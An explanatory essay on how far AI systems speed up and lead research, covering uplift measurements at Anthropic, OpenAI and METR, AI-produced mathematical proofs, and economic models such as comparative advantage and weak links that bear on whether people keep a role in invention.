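Researchers use "uplift" to mean the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of the people using it. Asking those people is the easiest way to measure uplift, but probably the worst. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff voting with emoji reactions estimated the uplift from the most capable internal model at about 12 times on average. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the result as very weak evidence.

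A twelvefold gain for individuals may mean a much smaller gain for the company. Staff may have been thinking only of the tasks they hand to Claude. If those tasks fill half their working day, finishing them 12 times faster makes the whole day's work only about 1.8 times faster. Much of the rest, such as waiting for a training run, may not speed up at all.

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that its models could do little. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion about risk, based on other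 evidence that included its own tests of the model.

An alternative is to run an experiment comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the data. More and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the benefit. Lower pay also changed who volunteered, and the researchers could not reliably time people running several agents at once.

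METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, gave every participant AI. It randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Each participant had eight hours of active human time, a measure of the person's effort.

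People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Random assignment makes this comparison much more convincing than a poll, since enthusiasts could not choose the better model. But the experiment did not test either model against no AI. The speed-up is close to the 1.9 in METR's assessment only by coincidence, because METR's figure compares rates of progress across a whole company.

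The task was also close to ideal for AI, because a script's running time is easy to measure and METR had already decided it was worth reducing. A researcher choosing between ten possible projects has no such measure. Bravansky and Mahamud published the result as a research note, which goes through less review than METR's full studies.

Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, estimated uplift from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the code was as good and concise as before and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output.

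Eight times the code might give a much smaller gain in research output. Suppose output is proportional to code^s, where s is the weight of coding in research and everything else stays fixed. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output if s = 1/2, and exactly twice the output if s = 1/3. These weights are only illustrations, and any such model assumes that the code is as valuable as before. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for programs that were never worth writing by hand, so the average line is probably worth less. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

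Testing the models on their own avoids the problem of measuring people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research, but reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Because the tests covered only public models, the results may lag behind what Anthropic and OpenAI have in use.

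### What Anthropic counts as leading

Anthropic is the only company to have quantified how much of its research is led by AI. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude's share of the company's merged code, over 80%, is better known but is a much weaker indication of who leads the research.

"Leads" means that Claude leads the work under human supervision, which is the third rung on the ladder of self-development. The figure also depends on how Anthropic's own models judged who led what. A model could easily overestimate its contribution if it is given a detailed record of what an agent did but not the conversation in which somebody had the idea. Nobody outside the company has checked these judgements.

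Even if every rating is right, the 26% figure doesn't measure how important the work led by Claude is. A laboratory might run a hundred routine comparisons for each decision about the design of its next model. If Claude led a quarter of the comparisons and none of the decisions, the figure would still be close to 26%. METR found that AI does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, which suggests that the 26% consists mainly of less important work.

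### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because people set the aims under this definition, reaching the goal doesn't show whether AI could set them.

In November, OpenAI published more detailed figures in *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often coding agents complete tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

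This is rapid improvement in seven months, but research projects consist of many such tasks. Suppose a project needs five consecutive tasks of two to four hours each, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each one. If success on one task does not affect the next, the agent finishes about one project in fifty without help. Real agents can retry, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but a person who corrects each failure before the next step still adds a great deal.

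The success rate varies widely with the kind of work. The figures below come from an OpenAI update and from iXBT's Russian-language report on it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
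| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Agents do best when they watch or explain something and worst when they must build something that other people will depend on. They are reliable enough to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but they usually fail to start one properly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff now hand over harder tasks, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

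OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day in October. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, the agents make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is only as reliable as answers to a hypothetical question, but it is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls.

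The same update contains some of the best evidence on who comes up with the ideas. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, although AI had helped carry them out. The division was less clear in pre-training, where specialists had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas.

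These researchers are not neutral judges of who had an idea, because they have an interest in their own importance. But their employer is trying to build an automated researcher, so it has an interest in the opposite answer, and it published their answers anyway. The researchers also thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing. One pre-training specialist was confident of being a better judge of ideas than AI, but not at all confident that this would last.

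### A test on unpublished questions

An agent that succeeds at separate tasks may still be unable to produce a complete piece of research that experts would accept. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

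The agents did all the engineering, and the original authors judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, the outcome was similar, so the failure was probably not specific to Claude.

Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. Authors who have already answered a question may also judge a different answer harshly, though they understand the question best. The result fits OpenAI's staff survey well, because in both cases the machines could carry out the work but fell short on judgement. The agents also had an advantage that a real researcher does not have, because somebody had already found a question worth answering.

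### When might the loop close?

No company claims to have a closed loop, and researchers disagree widely about when one might exist. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies and universities for a 2026 study. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed much more about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

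The fastest forecasts extend recent trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. Jack Clark gives a later estimate, a 60% chance before 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies have commercial reasons to set ambitious targets.

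Todd's extrapolation is risky because it starts from very few measurements. A share that rises from 1% to 26% in six months can keep climbing quickly for a while, but it cannot exceed 100%, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. Even full automation in Anthropic's sense might not mean that AI improves itself without people, because Claude could lead all the research under human supervision.

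Ramez Naam gives the best case for a slower timetable in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Many forecasts rely on benchmarks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and he argues that such tasks are unusually tidy. OpenAI's data allow an estimate of the longest task that its agents complete 80% of the time in real work. Between June and October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research.

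Mowshowitz reaches the opposite conclusion about the same scenario, finding that reality is several months ahead of it. Both could be right about their own evidence, since Mowshowitz looks at how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising and Naam looks at how long a task OpenAI's agents can finish in practice. Naam's measure seems more relevant to whether AI can improve itself without people, because that would require finishing long, untidy projects. But Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

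Sceptical forecasts have not done well recently either. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risks of advanced AI, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

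## Do machines already lead invention in other fields?

Inside AI companies, machines do a growing share of the research, while people still supply most of the important ideas. In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems have produced claimed solutions to some of the most famous problems since the summer of 2026, often with little human help. One way to tell whether machines led a discovery is to ask who chose the question, who had the idea, who did the work and who judged the result. The judging has to come before any decision about use, because nobody can sensibly use a result without knowing whether it is right.

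### Adam, a robot scientist

Machines made small discoveries on their own long before language models could. In 2009 Ross King, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, and his colleagues described a robot called Adam in the journal *Science*. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew of enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions, that yeast must contain but whose genes nobody had found. Adam looked for the missing genes in four steps:

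1. It picked one of these enzymes and searched databases for genes that make the same enzyme in other species.
2. If yeast had a similar gene, Adam formed the hypothesis that this was the missing one.
3. It chose yeast strains that lacked the gene and worked out which nutrients should change their growth if the hypothesis was right.
4. Its robotic equipment grew the strains and measured them, and its software tested the difference statistically.

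Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team then confirmed conclusions by hand. Some of the other hypotheses were not new, and Adam had proposed them because its database was incomplete.

Adam generated the hypotheses and did nearly all the work. But King's team had chosen the field and limited every hypothesis to one form, that a certain gene makes a certain enzyme. Adam had no way to assess whether yeast was worth studying. In Margaret Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity in a very small space.

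### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that this would cost between $100 and $1,000.

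OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved others.

Some of the claims have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Some come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share at about 42% of the main results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. The day after the release, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which left 719.

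People have to check any result without a Lean proof, and some of the results depend on one another. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither confirmed at the time, so a serious error in either could invalidate the proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, lists this proof among the headline results that most need independent checking.

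One of the largest claims, which human experts have examined in detail, concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open for over 160 years, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved the weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", in which none of them has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, the error is at most about 10^70, whereas the full hypothesis would reduce this bound to about 10^40.

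According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists found that the proof introduces no new concepts but combines well-known ideas in a surprising way. It relies partly on techniques pioneered by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, two of the mathematicians working to understand it. This does little to diminish the model's achievement, since a person who found the same combination would get full credit. But the result is a poor guide to what a single prompt can do, because it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability.

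### What the computer checks

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes the statement written in the code. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the problem mathematicians posed, and that the accompanying paper gives the same argument as the code.

OpenAI ran into the second difficulty with the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It announced a solution in September 2026, reportedly the work of as many as 10,000 agents, as Klainerman notes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, no computer has verified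 the proof that mathematicians have been studying in the paper.

The Yang–Mills problem concerns equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory "exists" in the strict mathematical sense. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the claim on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem, and relied on the computer to check the argument itself. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

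Even here, the model built on human work. Its proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished this half of it by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half, about the masses of particles, is still far off because nobody has laid similar groundwork.

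Without formal proofs, mistakes are common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool, OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived. Ordinary AI reviewers can't be relied on to catch such mistakes either. After a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a faulty proof, three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

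People make mistakes too. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while translating the very long proof of a theorem about finite groups into Lean. Such translation is getting much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. If this continues, people may soon need to check only the statements of theorems.

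### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, ran the model and decided what to publish. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a smaller test in which outsiders controlled the conditions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. He selected 68 that he considered both important and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each AI model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

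Four of the five models tested solved none of the 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, one for $218 and the other for $247. Epoch then gave it more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. All these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, but no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, because nobody knew in advance which problems the model could solve.

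Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the test harder than requiring an ordinary one. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The score also soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

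### An enzyme and a liver drug

Biology offers fewer clear cases, and the credit for one of them is disputed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times. The word "helped" is compatible with the group's account, but it could mean anything from supplying the central idea to refining someone else's. If the group is right, people chose the question and gathered much of the evidence, and Claude's share of the credit depends on what it added to the findings it received.

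The division of labour is clearer in an experiment with Google's AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In a study published in 2025, Gary Peltz of Stanford University and his colleagues asked the system for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off. The researchers tested them on lab-grown miniature livers, and two of the three reduced the scarring, while two drugs that Peltz had picked himself did not.

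Five drugs are far too few to show that the machine chooses drugs better than people do, and many drugs that work on laboratory tissue fail in patients. But the co-scientist did supply an idea that held up in an experiment, while people set the aim, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

### Who did what

| Case | Who chose the question | Who had the idea | Who did the work | Who judged the result |
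|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's yeast genes | King's team set the field and the form of hypothesis | Adam | Adam | Adam, then King's team |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Mathematicians posed the problems, OpenAI selected them | The model, using published methods | The model | Lean for about 42%, people for some of the rest |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians | The model, using known techniques | The model, with human editing | Lean and number theorists |
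| Yang–Mills existence | Mathematicians and physicists | The model, building on Balaban | The model | Lean for the proof, physicists for the statement |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Erdős, then Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Lean |
| Enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its own account | Disputed | The Copenhagen group and Claude, in disputed shares | Biologists |
| Liver fibrosis drugs | Peltz's team | AI co-scientist | Peltz's team | Peltz's team |

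People chose the question in every row, but in most of the mathematical cases this took very little effort because the problems were already famous. *Q* (2026), a METR note on the pace of discovery, gives the example of Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left all the mathematical choices to the model. METR adds that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

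A field can work on old questions for a while, but eventually someone has to pose new ones. In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would do this too, proposing conjectures and useful definitions within a few years. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, arguing that the creative core of mathematics lies in finding concepts rather than proving theorems. The cases in the table cannot settle this, because in all of them people gave the machine its question.

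People also still compete for the same answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours that an AI had proved one of the biggest conjectures in their field.

### Has discovery sped up?

Impressive single results might not change a field's overall pace of discovery. METR's August 2026 note compares rates of discovery before and after January 2026 in three areas. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

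The clearest change is in cyber security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of these. But more disclosed flaws need not mean much more danger. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed across all software grew by 45%, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers can first exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so the gap may still close.

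METR thinks mathematics has probably accelerated too, but finds this hard to measure. In combinatorics, researchers posted 743 preprints in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but a preprint need not contain much of a discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers in general do not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. A stricter measure is the number of problems solved from well-known lists that mathematicians drew up in advance. METR counted three solved with AI's help in 2026, which it calls weak evidence. Both studies appeared before OpenAI's October release, so they almost certainly understate how much mathematics has changed.

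METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms, which track measures such as the strength of a chess program and the time needed to train a small language model. One series follows the best proved bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. People have made every improvement to this bound so far. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication procedure applies to matrices of one fixed size and did not improve the bound.

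### Why fields with automatic checks move first

In mathematics and cyber security, unlike most fields, a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. Lean can verify a proof, and an attack that breaks into a test system shows that the flaw is real. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that this helps in training, because a model can learn from its mistakes when answers are clearly right or wrong. Automatic checks also make a system useful even if it usually fails. If it is right once in fifty attempts, its users can run all fifty and keep the one that passes. If each check took a year of laboratory work, checking the 49 failures would take 49 years of work.

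But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can also measure the speed of an algorithm, and METR found no acceleration there. METR suggests that people may have spent more on looking for security flaws, or that some subjects may be harder for language models. It also suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, in which case the public record would miss much of the progress.

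Adam shows that whether a machine can test ideas quickly matters more than whether the subject is abstract or physical. Its experiments involved living cells, but yeast grows quickly and a machine can measure the growth. Other parts of biology and chemistry could advance similarly if researchers find tests that are fast, cheap and reliable. Trials in patients are much harder to shorten, so AI might already be suggesting excellent drugs without anyone knowing yet. The lack of famous AI discoveries in slow fields and the success of AI in mathematics are therefore both weak evidence about whether machines can contribute to slow fields.

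Faster tests would not help much where experts disagree about what counts as a good result. METR notes that physicists, chemists and biologists judge one another's work mostly on qualitative grounds. Some of the most important judgements in mathematics are also qualitative. Klainerman gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel, who proved in the nineteenth century that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Lean could verify both arguments but could not determine which mattered more.

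## If machines did research better, would people still have a part in it?

People had a part in most of the discoveries described so far because the machines could not do everything. Even if machines became better than people at every research task, they might not always be the cheaper choice, because an hour spent on one job is an hour taken from another. This complicates the argument that human-led invention would end, which assumes that whoever does a job better and more cheaply gets it.

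### Why the slower researcher can still be useful

Suppose an AI can produce 100 hypotheses or run 50 experiments in a day, while a person can produce one hypothesis or run two experiments. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up two hypotheses for each experiment it runs, while the person gives up only half a hypothesis. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in experiments. David Ricardo, an English economist, used this reasoning in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade even with a partner that makes everything more efficiently.

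If each hypothesis is to be tested once, the AI working alone should spend a third of its day on hypotheses and the rest on experiments, which lets it test about 33.3 hypotheses. If the person runs two experiments, the total rises to about 34.7. If the person thinks up a hypothesis instead, the total rises only to about 33.7, so the person adds four times as much by running experiments.

This is a good reason to employ a person, but not to put them in charge. In this laboratory the machine has nearly all the ideas and the person helps to test them. The roles could be reversed in a field where the machine's biggest advantage is in running experiments, as may be true of AI research. According to a Hindustan Times article citing Joe Spisak, a researcher at Reflection AI, a frontier system given a rough sketch of an idea can increasingly design an experiment, try it on a small model and return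 with a plan. This work takes people hours and the machines about 30 minutes. A person working with such a system should probably choose the research directions, even if the system is slightly better at that too.

### What the person's day is worth

Comparative advantage guarantees that the person has something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Suppose the AI runs 50 experiments a day at a cost of $10, and the laboratory can buy as many days of its time as it likes. Each experiment then costs $0.20. The person runs two a day, so nobody would pay more than $0.40 for a day of their work. If training the person and checking their results costs more than $0.40 a day, the laboratory is better off without them.

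Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a common version of the hopeful argument in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* It holds that even if people were to a superintelligence as ants are to people, the superintelligence would always have something better to do with its time, so it might still gain by trading with them. But people also have better things to do than carry crumbs, and they don't hire ants to do it, because making an ant understand the job would take far more effort than the ant's work would save.

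The forty-cent figure depends on an unlimited supply of AI. In the example, the person's day is worth a twenty-fifth of the AI's day, whatever the AI's day costs. If the AI's day cost $2,400, roughly what the median OpenAI researcher spends on agents in a day at list prices, the person's day would be worth up to $96. People can therefore keep jobs that a machine would do better while computing is scarce.

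### Restrepo's economy

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages in the long run. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, making decisions and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature or judging court cases, can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. His main result is that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

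This seems to contradict Ricardo, since people should keep the work in which they have a comparative advantage. Suppose people ran all the laboratory's experiments and machines produced all its hypotheses. If computing then grew a thousandfold while the number of people stayed the same, untested hypotheses would pile up, and the owners would do better to move some computing to experiments. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods requires only one country to specialise. If the other country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the goods' relative price.

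When all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is:

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Here Q is the amount of computing, A is the output from each unit of it, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), the compute-equivalent of that skill, is the computing needed to replace one such person in the task where replacement takes the most computing. In the laboratory, replacing the person takes 1/100 of an AI-day for hypotheses and 1/25 for experiments, so the compute-equivalent is the larger figure, 1/25. The wage, A × CEU(s), stops growing even as Q keeps rising, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

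On Restrepo's figures, the world's computers are still well short of the combined computing power of all human brains. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. The world's computers therefore matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown since, but matching eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the early 2023 level. These comparisons are very rough, because an AI might need much more or much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

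Forty cents a day might not mean ruin, because prices might also have fallen. Restrepo argues that total wages, measured by what they buy, would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so competition would keep their total pay at least that high. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. He thinks the loss would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both, but this might not happen in time for the people affected. The result also doesn't guarantee any particular worker's wage. A scientist with a rare skill could earn a large premium until machines learned the last task that needed it, and then lose that premium all at once.

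Restrepo then lets machines do scientific work too. If g is the growth rate of computing, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 and computing growing by 20% a year, output grows by 40% a year. This is very fast but not an explosion, partly because he assumes that computing grows at a fixed rate whatever the machines discover, and that AI eventually stops getting more efficient at each task. These assumptions leave out the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. He also finds that if an economy starts with less knowledge than its resources could support, it should give science more than its long-run share of computing early on, so researchers might face competition from machines sooner than hotel staff do.

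### When a few tasks hold up the rest

Restrepo's result requires machines to be able to do everything at some finite cost. Many growth economists think the tasks that resist automation will matter more. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, such tasks are bottlenecks that can limit growth, though growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones later applied the same reasoning to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises him as arguing that the steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas.

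Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. Their model treats the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution, written σ, below 1. This means that more of one task can only partly make up for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of:

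(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1/2, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also consider machines that are infinitely productive at cognitive work making up a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

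The same formula can illustrate what might happen to research.

| Share of research costs where machines become infinitely productive | Research output if σ = 0.3 | Research output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. With σ = 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies output by five, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A laboratory with very capable machines might therefore see modest results for years, then very large ones as the machines took over the remaining tasks.

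In the long run, the outcome depends on whether the tasks that need a person disappear. If 5% of tasks always need one, growth in the model eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Workers then receive practically all income because capital's share falls to zero. Restrepo reaches the opposite result, with labour's share falling to zero, because he assumes that the hardest task to automate, which nobody has yet identified, is expensive for a machine but not impossible.

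Growth figures will not soon show whether people will still have a part in research. When Jones and Tonetti project past trends in automation forward, growth follows the same path for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. In that projection, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. But if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

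These projections are preliminary and rely on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines across private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

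Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to overcome them sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more simply that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University described a scenario in which faster progress soon overcomes the hard parts of AI research too, according to Hindustan Times. Better AI might remove a bottleneck such as choosing which experiments to run, but it would not so easily remove a rule that a doctor must sign a form.

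The weak-link argument is a good reason to expect people to be useful for some time. It supports human leadership only if the tasks left to people involve leading. Jones (2026) describes such a task in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* when he writes that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test". But the tasks that he and Tonetti expect to stay human for decades also include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. People who do this work could be essential and very well paid without choosing what anyone invents.

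### Slow experiments and human hands

Physical experiments are the most familiar bottleneck in invention. They can slow the work without keeping people in charge of it, as with the six years of trials in the earlier drug example.

Much of the delay is waiting rather than work. Learning whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Enrolling more patients can give a clear answer sooner if the drug acts quickly, but it won't reveal a side effect that appears only in the fifth year.

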